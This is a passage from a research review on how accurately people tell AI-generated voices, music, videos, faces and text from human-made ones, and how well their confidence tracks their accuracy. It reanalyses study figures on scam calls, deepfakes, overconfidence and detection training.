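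Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, with every "unsure" answer counted as a mistake. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but a listener who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time would also average 37.5%. Individual scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16, so a few listeners may have heard a real difference. With so few listeners and only four voices, the study can't show how well people would do with other callers.

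Listeners took pauses, stumbles and filler words as signs of a person, although the scripts for both kinds of voice contained the same ones. They took a flat delivery as a sign of AI, so they misjudged some human recordings. Some reasoned that a bank would use an automated system, whatever the voice sounded like. Listeners who had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme were right about 40% of the time, only slightly above the average.

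These listeners knew that some of the voices were AI-generated, unlike most people who answer the phone. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The closest experimental evidence on unwarned listeners also concerns politicians. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people what came to mind after reading, hearing or watching short political speeches. Participants expressed suspicion about 13.0% of the synthetic audio recordings and 8.6% of the real ones.

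None of these researchers tested listeners on a live call, where they could ask questions. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended ones, because longer, spontaneous clips were easier to judge. This may help less if the caller's software can improvise and hesitate convincingly. Knowing whether a voice is synthetic also doesn't show whether the call is a scam, since a real bank may use a synthetic voice and a thief may call in person.

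### Does skill with faces carry over to voices?

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) tested whether people have a general talent for detection, so that those who are good at recognising AI-generated faces are also good with voices. In the study, 172 adults aged 18 to 30 each judged 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them real. The voices were Lavan and colleagues' real recordings and clones.

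Participants were right about 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices. Their average d' was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. Their scores on the two tasks correlated at only about 0.15, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

This is weaker evidence against a general talent than the paper's title suggests. More than a third of the participants scored at or below chance on the voices, and luck accounts for much of the difference between people on a test this hard. With 40 voices, luck alone would give d' scores a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, and the actual standard deviation was 0.45. The correlation could therefore have been as low as 0.15 even if the two abilities were moderately linked.

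Still, there is no good reason to assume that skill with faces carries over to listening. Chow and colleagues found that the best predictor of success with faces was general object recognition, a visual ability with no obvious use in listening. Earlier work cited in the face and voice study found that super-recognisers' advantage with still faces does not consistently extend even to video. Anyone choosing people to examine suspicious recordings should test them on recordings, even if they do well with photographs.

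Participants who were more confident about faces were also more confident about voices, with a correlation of about 0.8, although they did much worse on voices. They were only slightly more confident when they were right about a voice than when they were wrong.

Lavan and colleagues also asked participants which features of the voices they had used to judge them. Those who said they relied on breathing were slightly more accurate, even though the researchers had edited the breaths out. The link is probably a coincidence, since the researchers tested eight features.

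### Music

Many news outlets reported a survey in which 97% of people failed to tell AI music from human music. The streaming company Deezer (2025), which has its own software for detecting AI music, paid for the survey. The polling firm Ipsos ran it with 9,000 adults in eight countries. Participants heard two AI-generated tracks and one human track.

Deezer says that participants had to determine whether three tracks were fully AI-generated, which suggests that they had to be right about all three to pass. Someone guessing at random would do that one time in eight. The Independent reported that they had to pick out the human track, which someone guessing at random would do one time in three. Under either rule, a 3% pass rate is too low for participants who were choosing each answer with equal probability.

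If participants had to get all three tracks right, a strong tendency to answer "human" could explain the result. Listeners who heard no difference and called 80% of tracks human would get all three right only about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The 97% figure therefore isn't an error rate for individual tracks, and it doesn't show that people were worse than chance at telling them apart. The test also used only rock tracks, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

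The survey's mix of tracks also differs from what people normally hear. Fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of daily uploads to Deezer but only about 0.5% of streams, and up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. AI tracks are therefore far more common among the uploads Deezer's staff check than among the songs an ordinary listener hears.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They collected songs that people had made with the music generator Suno and posted on Reddit, and paired them with songs by independent artists from a collection assembled in 2019, before Suno's release. They analysed answers from 308 listeners, who each judged four pairs. When the songs in a pair were chosen at random, listeners who picked one song as AI-generated were right 53% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. When the songs were similar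 in genre and sound, they were right 66% of the time.

These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so none of these answers identified it. If they count as wrong, listeners were right only 34% of the time.

Similar pairs are plausibly easier because listeners can compare the singing or sound quality without being distracted by different styles. Matching had the opposite effect in Gauthier's face comparisons, because people noticed a difference but misread it. However, Figueiredo and colleagues used only ten similar pairs, and the benefit of similarity was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.10) in a model that allowed for some pairs being harder than others.

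In the same model, listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than those with less than a year's experience. Listeners who already knew about AI music services also did better, and older listeners did worse. Many listeners cited the vocals or lyrics to explain their answers, and those who focused on vocals or technical qualities were more often right. Most listeners were native Portuguese speakers and any lyrics were in English, so they may have missed clues that a native English speaker would notice.

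### What words, sound and picture add

Some fake videos alter footage of a real scene. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's, while lip-syncing changes a speaker's mouth to fit new words. Reenactment transfers one person's expressions and head movements to another's face. In other fake videos, an AI model generates the whole scene from a written description or a still picture.

Groh and colleagues mainly used lip-synced videos to measure how much the words, sound and picture of a speech help people judge whether it is real. In their first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, in several formats. Actors imitated the politicians' voices in the fabricated speeches. In the third experiment, with 1,006 other people, a text-to-speech system replaced the actors.

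| Format | Accuracy with actors' voices | Accuracy with synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

The words alone helped little. Sound helped much more when an actor supplied the voice, which suggests many participants recognised a poor impression of a politician rather than a machine-generated voice. In a separate experiment, people told the politicians' real voices from the actors' about 80% of the time.

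The first experiment, unlike the third, also gave participants feedback after every answer, so the voices may not explain the whole difference. The second experiment is a fairer comparison because the same 302 people judged both kinds of fake. They caught 83% of the updated videos with actors' voices and 72% of those with synthetic voices.

Real footage can also make a false voice more believable. When Groh and colleagues played politicians' real and imitated voices without a picture, participants attributed 55% of them to an actor. With genuine footage of the politician, they attributed only 45% to an actor, although the share of imitations was the same.

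The third experiment also varied the proportion of fakes, with some participants seeing 4 fabricated speeches out of 20 and others seeing 16. Those who saw 16 were about 6 percentage points less likely to catch a fabricated speech and 7 points more likely to accept a real one. Without feedback, people may judge each item against the others they have just seen, as Lavan and colleagues' listeners seem to have done. If so, people may not become more suspicious as AI content becomes more common.

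### Strategies for judging altered faces

Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 adults aged 21 to 40 how they judged videos of public figures. The 20 clips came from YouTube and similar sites, and half were fakes made by face swapping, lip-syncing or reenactment. Each person judged four clips. They identified 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real clips, which gives a d' of about 1.4.

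Participants who mentioned the person's appearance, such as irregular facial features, were right about 84% of the fakes. Those who mentioned production quality were right about only 48% of the fakes and 41% of the real clips. Genuine videos can be blurry or badly lit, and fakes can look professional. But participants selected their reasons after judging a clip, so someone who had spotted a distorted face would naturally mention it. The figures therefore can't show that telling everyone to study faces would raise accuracy on fakes to 84%.

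In about three quarters or more of trials, participants said they had combined what they saw, heard and knew. People who know how a politician normally talks can use that knowledge to spot a fake, but it doesn't help them judge a clip of strangers or a waterfall.

### Generated scenes

Viewers have been right 60% to 66% of the time in recent tests of fully or partly generated scenes, including the everyday clips that Xue and colleagues made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the highest accuracy, 66.4%, in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*. Their 40 participants each judged 20 five-second clips, half generated by Google's Veo 3.1. The clips showed physics demonstrations, nature, wildlife, food or sport, with no identifiable people. The participants' errors imply a d' of about 0.85.

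Accuracy depends heavily on how the video was made. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people silent clips from three generators and found very different hit rates:

- 43% for scenes that Veo 3 generated from text
- 49% for real footage that Wan VACE extended beyond the edges of the frame
- 79% for still pictures that LTX Video animated

Participants also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated. They could therefore barely distinguish Veo 3's scenes from real footage (d' of about 0.2) but readily recognised LTX Video's (about 1.2). The researchers used a different model for each method, and only six clips of each kind, so we can't tell whether scenes generated from text are harder to recognise as AI-generated or Veo 3 is a better model.

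Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers tended to assume videos were synthetic, but their figures imply that viewers answered "AI" for slightly fewer than half of the clips. Real nature scenes were an exception, since viewers mistook about 52% of them for AI.

Results for early face swaps are a poor guide to how well people will judge generated scenes. A face swap can go wrong only in and around the face, because a camera recorded everything else, so viewers know where to look. They are also used to noticing small irregularities in faces. In a generated scene, the fault can be anywhere and may last only a moment. In one of Shi and colleagues' clips, a tennis ball changed from green to brown while a faster orange ball rolled past.

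Eye movements fit this explanation. Earlier studies found that people looked at face-swapped videos differently from real ones, often concentrating on the mouth. Shi and colleagues found almost no difference in where people looked between real and generated scenes. They suggest that the earlier differences may have reflected what viewers believed about a video rather than whether it was fake.

Low scores on face swaps don't carry over to fully generated scenes. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people caught 71% of easy deepfake videos but only 25% of very difficult ones. A generated scene may contain errors that even the best face swap would not, such as an object that changes colour or splits in two.

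Of the 40 people in the eye-tracking study, 25 said they looked for specific faults, such as events that broke the laws of physics. The other 15 relied on a general impression, for example that everything looked too perfect. Those who looked for specific faults examined more points in each video. But participants who mistook a generated video for a real one also looked at more points than those who recognised it, presumably because they kept searching for a fault and never found one.

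## Do people know how well they do?

As a group, the American adults who judged silent clips for Xue and colleagues predicted their average score almost exactly, but each person's prediction was a poor guide to their own score. Other researchers report clear overconfidence. The findings differ partly because "overconfidence" can mean three different mistakes, and partly because people seem more overconfident when a test is hard.

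### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three mistakes that psychologists had often treated as one. Overestimation is expecting a higher score than one gets. Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among other people than one's score warrants. Overprecision is being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. Xue and colleagues measured each as a difference:

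overestimation = expected % correct − actual % correct

overplacement = estimated percentile − actual percentile

overprecision = average % certainty − actual % correct

A percentile is roughly the share of other people whom someone outperforms. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

People can make one of these mistakes without the others. For example, a participant might expect to classify 14 of the 18 clips correctly and to beat 70 out of 100 people, and be 60% sure of each answer on average. If she gets 11 right, or 61%, which was about the 46th percentile in the study, she has overestimated her score by 17 percentage points and her rank by 24 percentile points, but her average certainty was almost exactly right.

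Overestimation and overprecision are hard to separate when a question has only two answers. Someone who is too sure that a clip is AI-made has also overestimated their chance of being right about it. Moore and Healy recommend asking people about their score on a whole test instead. For example, a participant who was 90% sure of getting at most 10 clips right, but got 13, has underestimated their score and been too sure of the estimate. Xue and colleagues asked participants how certain they were about each clip, and acknowledge that this can't cleanly separate the two mistakes.

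Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect overprecision. Moore and Healy describe experiments in which people were asked questions such as how long the Nile is, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. The correct number fell inside the range less than half the time. But giving a range is different from answering "AI" or "human", so the finding may not carry over to detection.

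Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, also differs from resolution, which is how much more confident people are when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose two people each get 60% of their answers right. The first is 60% sure of every answer, which is perfect calibration, but nobody can tell from that confidence which answers to trust. The second is 95% sure when right and 80% sure when wrong. This person is overconfident by 29 points on average, but a colleague could catch every mistake by rechecking the answers marked 80%.

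### Confidence in the video study

Xue and colleagues asked 973 participants to predict their score and rank before seeing any clips, then to rate their certainty after each one.

| Form of overconfidence | Participants' own estimate | Actual result | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 61.9% correct | 62.5% correct | −0.6 points |
| Overprecision | 63.7% sure | 62.5% correct | +1.2 points |
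| Overplacement | 63rd percentile | 50th percentile | +12.8 points |

The first two gaps were too small to distinguish from zero, while the third was clearly real. Individuals can misjudge themselves even when the average gap is near zero. The gap between expected and actual scores had a standard deviation of 22 points, so about a third of participants probably guessed more than 22 points too high or too low.

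The published figures also allow an estimate of how much individuals knew about their own performance. If people's predictions had been unrelated to their scores, the gap between the two would have had a standard deviation of about 23.7 points. The actual standard deviation was 22.1, which implies a correlation of only about 0.13. By the same calculation for single answers, participants were only about 4.6 points more certain when they were right than when they were wrong.

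The close match between the average prediction and the average score is partly a coincidence. Participants made their predictions without knowing how hard the clips would be, and the researchers had chosen the clips partly by difficulty. The same predictions would have been about 11 points too high for material as hard as that in Cooke and colleagues' survey, where accuracy was 51%, and about 23 points too low for portraits as easy as those that people judged correctly 85% of the time.

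The 12.8 points of overplacement may also be misleading, because participants estimated their rank among 100 American adults, but the researchers compared that estimate with their rank among the other participants. The average rank within any group is the 50th percentile, so the 12.8 points are the average estimate minus 50. If the participants were better at the task than Americans in general, some of them were right to place themselves above the middle.

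That advantage would have to be fairly large to explain the whole gap. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average estimate would be correct if American adults in general scored about 56% on these clips, six points below the participants. Some advantage is possible, because more than half of the participants had a university degree and only 27% were Republicans, who scored lower than Democrats in this study. But the researchers recruited participants to match the population on age, gender and race, so a six-point advantage seems unlikely, and most of the overplacement is probably real.

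### Why harder tests produce more overconfidence

People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. They make the opposite mistakes about rank. Most people think they are worse than others at hard tasks, such as juggling or riding a unicycle, and better than others at easier ones, such as driving.

Moore and Healy explain both patterns without assuming vanity. After a test, people have only a vague impression of how they did, and they know even less about everyone else. It is therefore sensible for them to stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially when estimating other people's scores. In symbols, if *m* is the score someone expected before the test and *y* is the person's impression of the score afterwards, the best estimate is

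m + w(y − m)

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on three variances: how much tests differ in difficulty (D), how much people differ in skill (P), and how much error there is in people's impressions of their own scores (N). It is (D + P)/(D + P + N) for one's own score and D/(D + P + N) for someone else's, because an impression of one's own performance is evidence about the difficulty of the test but not about another person's skill.

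Suppose D and P are equal and N is twice as large, which gives weights of one half and one quarter. If people expect 65% but the test is so hard that they score 51%, they will on average estimate 58% for themselves and 61.5% for others. They overestimate their own scores by seven points, yet think they did worse than other people. If the test is easy and they score 85%, they will estimate 75% for themselves and 70% for others, so they underestimate their own scores but think they did better than other people. In this invented example, the same cautious reasoning looks like overconfidence on the hard test and underconfidence on the easy one.

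Most detection experiments give no feedback, so participants must have an especially vague sense of how well they did. Their estimates of their scores should therefore stay close to what they expected beforehand, and they will seem more overconfident as the material gets harder.

Most reports of overconfidence come from hard tests, as this account predicts. *Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants each saw eight authentic videos and eight deepfakes, and rated their confidence. They overestimated their ability, and neither a financial incentive nor raising their awareness of the problem made them more accurate.

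The first half of that subtitle is a little too strong, because participants had a weak ability to detect deepfakes, though they overestimated it. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues give the accuracy in that experiment as 58%, which they describe as above chance. According to a summary from Lancaster University, participants called 67.4% of the videos authentic, even though the researchers had told them that half were fake. These figures imply that participants caught about 40% of the deepfakes and wrongly rejected about 25% of the authentic videos, for a d' of about 0.4.

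Dunn and colleagues' test of generated faces was harder still. Super-recognisers were 57% accurate and the other volunteers 51%. Gilbert quotes Dunn as saying that people were consistently confident even when their performance didn't match, but doesn't say how large the mismatch was. Amy Dawel, another of the researchers, suggests that people have become confident by playing with popular tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E, whose faces are less realistic than those from the most advanced generators. If so, their confidence may be reasonable for faces made by those tools but too high for the ones in the test.

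The hard-easy effect doesn't explain why Xue and colleagues' participants ranked themselves too high, because they gave their ranks before the test and Moore and Healy's theory is about what people conclude afterwards. Xue and colleagues suggest that people know less about others than about themselves. That would explain why the ranks were inaccurate, but not why they were too high on average. Researchers could easily test another prediction of Moore and Healy's theory, that after judging very realistic material, people will think others did better than they themselves did.

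### Are the worst judges the most overconfident?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described a tendency, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, for the least competent people to overrate themselves the most. Köbis and colleagues found that low performers were especially overconfident, and Xue and colleagues say their results are consistent with the effect. The lowest group in Xue's study was the 247 people who got at most nine of the 18 clips right. They scored 45% on average but had expected 59%, and they were 62% sure of their answers. The highest group scored 82% and had expected only 64%.

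Luck would produce much of this pattern even if everyone judged their own ability well. Suppose every participant had exactly the same ability and a 62.5% chance of being right about each clip. Their scores would still vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 18) = 0.114, or 11.4 percentage points

The actual standard deviation of the scores was 13.7 points, which is a variance of 187. Luck may account for 130 of that, or roughly 70%.

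The lowest group therefore contains many ordinary judges who were unlucky. They made their predictions beforehand and couldn't have foreseen the bad luck, so their predictions look too high. Similarly, the highest group contains many people who were lucky, so their predictions look too low. If the remaining 30% of the variance reflects lasting ability, each group's average on a new set of clips should be only about 30% as far from the overall average as it was on the first set.

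| Clips classified correctly | Expected score | Actual score | Likely score on new clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| 10 or 11 | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| 12 or 13 | 64% | 69% | 64% |
| 14 to 18 | 64% | 82% | 68% |

By the estimates in the last column, the lowest group overestimated its ability by about two points rather than 14, and the highest group underestimated its by about four points rather than 17 or 18. The calculation is rough, partly because the clips varied in difficulty and participants saw different selections. But it leaves little evidence that the worst judges badly overestimate themselves.

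Low scorers' mistakes about their rank are harder to attribute to luck. The lowest group was at the 13th percentile by score. After the same allowance for luck, its lasting ability would be at about the 30th on average, but its members placed themselves at the 59th. Members of the highest group, whose lasting ability would be at about the 72nd percentile, placed themselves at the 67th. People of all abilities gave similar estimates, so those well below average ranked themselves far too high.

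The same problem affects Köbis and colleagues' finding about low performers. With 16 videos and 58% accuracy, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Researchers could avoid the problem by using half of each person's answers to identify the worst judges and the other half to measure their overconfidence, because bad luck in the first half would not carry over to the second.

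The worst judges could still be the most overconfident when people share a mistaken belief about what to look for. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, for example, some participants saw a clear difference between generated and real faces but misread it, so they had good reason to feel sure and were usually wrong. Because this kind of error doesn't come from chance, it would reappear on a new set of faces. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite this experiment and one by Bray and colleagues as evidence that people are overconfident about faces.

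### Why confidence ratings need percentages

Many detection experiments ask people to rate their confidence in words or on a short numeric scale. Researchers can use these ratings to tell which answers people are more confident about, but not to measure how much confidence exceeds accuracy, because nobody knows what percentage a participant means by "somewhat confident" or 4 out of 5.

In their study of scam calls, Bhatti and colleagues had listeners rate their confidence on four verbal levels, from "not confident at all" to "very confident". They report that 47% of the 22 listeners were "very confident" about at least five of the 16 clips, although no whole number of listeners gives that figure (10 would be 45% and 11 would be 50%). Half the listeners were very confident about some of the AI clips that most of them took for human. Since their average d' was about zero, they had little reason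 to be very confident about anything. This is reasonable evidence of overprecision, but verbal ratings can't show whether the listeners were too confident by 10 points or by 40.

The listeners seemed to notice that the task was hard. After hearing all the clips, 54.5% said their confidence had fallen as they went along, while 22.7% said it had risen. None had learned which answers were right, so they must have noticed some of the difficulty without feedback.

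Comparing two groups on the same scale gives stronger evidence. In Russell and colleagues' study, the four people who did not use language models for writing did little better than guessing, but rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The five experts, who caught 93% of the AI articles, averaged 4.39. If 1 means 50% sure and 5 means 100% sure, the non-experts were about 88% sure and the experts about 92%. The experts' confidence would then be about right, and the non-experts would be overconfident by about 35 percentage points.

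A different conversion, in which 1 means 0% sure, makes the non-experts about 76% sure and the experts 85%, so the experts would be underconfident. But if both groups used the scale in the same way, any conversion that makes the experts' confidence roughly right makes the non-experts far too confident. The experts' confidence also fell to 4.21 when they judged articles by o1-pro, which they had more trouble with, so they had some sense of when the task was harder. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only four non-experts, all judging the same 60 articles.

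Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' measure of confidence mixes confidence with accuracy. They asked 2,203 students to rate faces from 1 ("fake") to 10 ("real"). They used the rating itself as the confidence score for real faces and reversed it for generated ones. A student who was certain that a generated face was real would therefore give it a 10 and get a confidence score of 1, the lowest possible. The average scores were 6.77 for real faces and 4.11 for generated ones. The researchers interpret the lower score as low confidence about generated faces, but the difference may mean only that students tended to call faces real.

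### When confidence is a useful guide

Overconfident people can still be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested this in *Can You Trust What You See?* with the kind of photographs that people submit in legal and consumer disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each of 136 adults judged ten real photographs and ten images from a pool made with six generators. They answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, and 64.8% of their other answers were correct.

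Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("guessing") to 7 ("completely certain"). Accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7. The 30% is puzzling, since guessing should be right about half the time. Few answers may have had that rating, because the average was 5.18, or participants may have had doubts about images that misled them.

Tan and colleagues' figures suggest that participants were overconfident, although the researchers conclude that confidence was well calibrated. They converted the confidence ratings to percentages by treating 1 as 50% sure, 7 as 100% sure and the steps between as equal. The average rating converts to about 85% sure, which is 20 points above the actual accuracy. The reported calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is also 20 points (0.20), so nearly all of it must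 have been overconfidence.

These participants had good resolution but poor calibration, if their ratings were converted to percentages correctly. The conversion may be wrong, since a rating of 5, which the researchers counted as 83%, could have meant 65% to many participants. The top of the scale is less ambiguous, and people who said they were completely certain were wrong 18% of the time.

Confidence may also have predicted accuracy here mainly because some images were easy to identify. Participants correctly identified 93% of the images from one generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. If they were sure about the obvious fakes and doubtful about the rest, confidence would predict accuracy across the whole set but might not among the most realistic images. Response times fit this explanation. Of the fastest fifth of answers, 72% were right, compared with 61%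 of the slowest fifth, presumably because people decided quickly when they saw something obvious.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* asked people about their confidence once, after they had judged all 20 portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reanalysed the answers of 1,667 participants and found a correlation of 0.38 between confidence and accuracy. More confident people therefore tended to be more accurate, but confidence accounted for only about 14% of the variation in their accuracy rankings.

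That correlation compares people rather than answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone knew which of their own answers were right. It also can't show whether participants' confidence matched their accuracy, because it would be the same if every participant had been 20 points more confident.

Still, the correlation of 0.38 is well above the 0.13 in the video study. Luck in the video scores explains some of the difference, since the video correlation might have been about 0.24 without it. Age could explain more, as accuracy on the portraits fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. If older participants knew they were likely to do worse, the correlation would partly reflect what people know about their age group rather than about themselves. Checking whether the correlation holds among people of the same age would help test this.

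### Overconfidence and sharing

Xue and colleagues examined whether overconfidence was linked to willingness to share AI content. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each clip with family or friends on a seven-point scale, and the average was only 2.4. People with more overprecision were more willing to share, even after the researchers accounted for the other two forms of overconfidence and for differences such as age, education and use of AI tools. Each standard deviation of overprecision, about 20 points, went with a rating 0.33 points higher. Overestimation and overplacement had no clear link with willingness to share when the researchers considered all three together.

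Participants with more overprecision, meaning excessive certainty in their judgement, were more willing to share a clip when they thought it was human-made and less willing when they thought it was AI-made. This suggests that people who feel sure are more ready to act on their judgement. The worry is that someone who is sure an AI-made clip is real will pass it on as real.

The study can't show that overprecision causes sharing. People who often use AI tools were also more willing to share, and that link was nearly twice as strong as the one with overprecision. Overprecision is certainty minus accuracy, so low accuracy could explain part of its link with sharing. Participants had also just judged where each clip came from, which may have made its origin seem more important than it would on a social media feed. And people may share a clip they know is AI-made, which deceives nobody if the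 recipient knows too.

### Who is overconfident, and about what?

Older participants in the video study were more overconfident in all three ways. They did worse than younger people but did not lower their estimates to match. People who used AI tools more often, or who rated their knowledge of AI more highly, were also more overconfident. They did better than other participants, but their estimates were higher by an even larger margin. Men and women did not differ.

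The link with AI knowledge is partly circular. The researchers measured what they call AI literacy with three statements, one of which was "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'". Someone who strongly agrees with that statement is already claiming to be good at detection and will predict a high score. The finding therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

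Overplacement, the belief that one does better than others, has the best support as an average tendency. Xue and colleagues found a clear gap in a large sample, but their participants were American adults predicting how well they would judge videos, and nobody seems to have shown that overplacement holds for text, voices or pictures. There is also good evidence that people overestimate their own performance on difficult deepfake videos, where accuracy was only a little above chance, but Xue and colleagues found no overestimation on average with somewhat easier clips.

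Overprecision is likely among people who lack relevant experience and face realistic material. The clearest examples are Russell and colleagues' non-experts and the listeners in the scam-call study, but the two groups total only 26 people. Results from Tan and colleagues' larger group also suggest overprecision, at least among people who said they were completely certain. Of these studies, only the video study asked for percentages directly, and it found almost no overprecision on average.

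There is stronger evidence that people misjudge their own ability than that they tend to err in one direction. Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI-manipulated videos by Fatima, Wu and Uzun in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% were underconfident. Telling everyone to be less sure would help the overconfident participants but make the underconfident ones' confidence even less accurate.

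## Can training or automatic detectors help?

About an hour of practice can make people much better at recognising one kind of AI-generated face. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, asked 45 people to rate about 100 faces on six overall qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told participants which faces were AI-generated but left them to learn from the examples how the six qualities differed between generated and real faces.

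Participants took tests before and after the training, using faces that were not in the training. In one test, they saw two real faces and one generated face and picked the generated one. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, according to Dawel, Mah and colleagues' *People can learn to spot AI faces*. Guessing would score 33%, so they began barely above chance. Under the standard model, d' rose from about 0.2 to about 1.6. An unbiased judge with those d' values would score 55% and 80% on single faces. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. Their confidence matched their accuracy only after training, and they became surer of their correct answers.

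People may improve at a test just by taking it twice, so the researchers ran a control study in which participants repeated the test without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. The control study can't show that the six ratings matter, because people might learn as much from looking at 100 labelled faces without rating them. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training with new participants, who improved just as much. The training worked equally well online.

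All the generated faces came from StyleGAN3, a successor to the generator in Miller and colleagues' hyperrealism experiment. The lead researcher, Amy Dawel, says in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that the team still has to find out whether the training helps with other generators. It may not, because StyleGAN's faces are more typical than real ones, but in the study that used faces from a diffusion model, people rated the real faces as less distinctive. Someone who had learned to distrust typical faces might do worse on such a set than someone with no training.

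A shorter course, DISCERN-AI, also worked with StyleGAN2 faces. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people. Participants did worse than chance without the training and better than chance after it, even when tested again 20 days later. The full session takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). It teaches people to reverse how they read some cues (a familiar, well-proportioned face is more likely to be generated), to notice others, such as a highly polished image, and to ignore smooth skin and smiles. Hit rates rose and false alarms fell, so people got better at telling the faces apart rather than just more suspicious. Computer models trained on the same cues reached 94% accuracy, which suggests that the trainees still missed much of the information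 in the cues.

### Why training on visible flaws helps less

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, also used StyleGAN3 but taught people to look for flaws. In about five minutes of training, participants saw six generated faces with flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and judged ten practice faces with feedback. Different people took the test with and without training. Some judged single faces and others picked the generated face from a pair.

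| Group | Hit rate (single faces) | d' (single faces) | c (single faces) | Accuracy (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |

The training brought ordinary viewers only up to chance. Their hit rate rose by 20 points, but by the standard formulas, about three fifths of that rise came from viewers being more willing to answer "not real". When they judged items in pairs, where this bias can't help, they improved by only six points.

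Super-recognisers gained about as much from the training as ordinary viewers did. Gray and colleagues had reasoned that super-recognisers would gain less from a lesson about flaws if their advantage came from spotting them. The result suggests that super-recognisers use other cues, which fits Dunn and colleagues' finding that they distrust very average faces. Trained participants also took nearly twice as long over each single face, so some of the improvement may come from looking more carefully.

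Training people to look for flaws can also increase false alarms. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, divided 184 people into two groups and taught one to inspect the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn. The trained group then caught more generated faces but also mistook more real faces for generated ones. Some of the advice may have been backwards, since participants learned that a lopsided face might be AI-generated, whereas Dawel and colleagues found that generated faces tend to be more symmetrical than real ones.

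Many of the flaws people look for seem to help little. In the large portrait experiment where people averaged 85%, participants ticked the cues they had relied on. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reanalysed their answers, adjusting for age, sex and device. Of nine visual cues, only texture was associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 points. People who said they had looked at the eyes or checked for garbled text did slightly worse.

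These results favour training on overall impressions, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Dawel and colleagues gave their participants about an hour of practice on 100 labelled faces, while Gray and colleagues gave theirs five minutes and 16 faces. An experiment that used the same training time and number of examples for both methods would show how much of the difference comes from what people learn to look for.

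### Feedback on texts

Feedback can improve people's judgement of text, even without advice about cues. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. A person wrote one passage in each pair, and GPT-4o wrote the other as a continuation of the same person's text. One group learned after each answer whether it was right, while the other learned its score only at the end.

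Participants who received immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence began to match their accuracy more closely. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. They had started with wrong ideas about how rigid and how readable AI writing is, and nothing in the task corrected them. The benefit of feedback also makes it more plausible that Russell and colleagues' expert readers gained their skill partly through experience.

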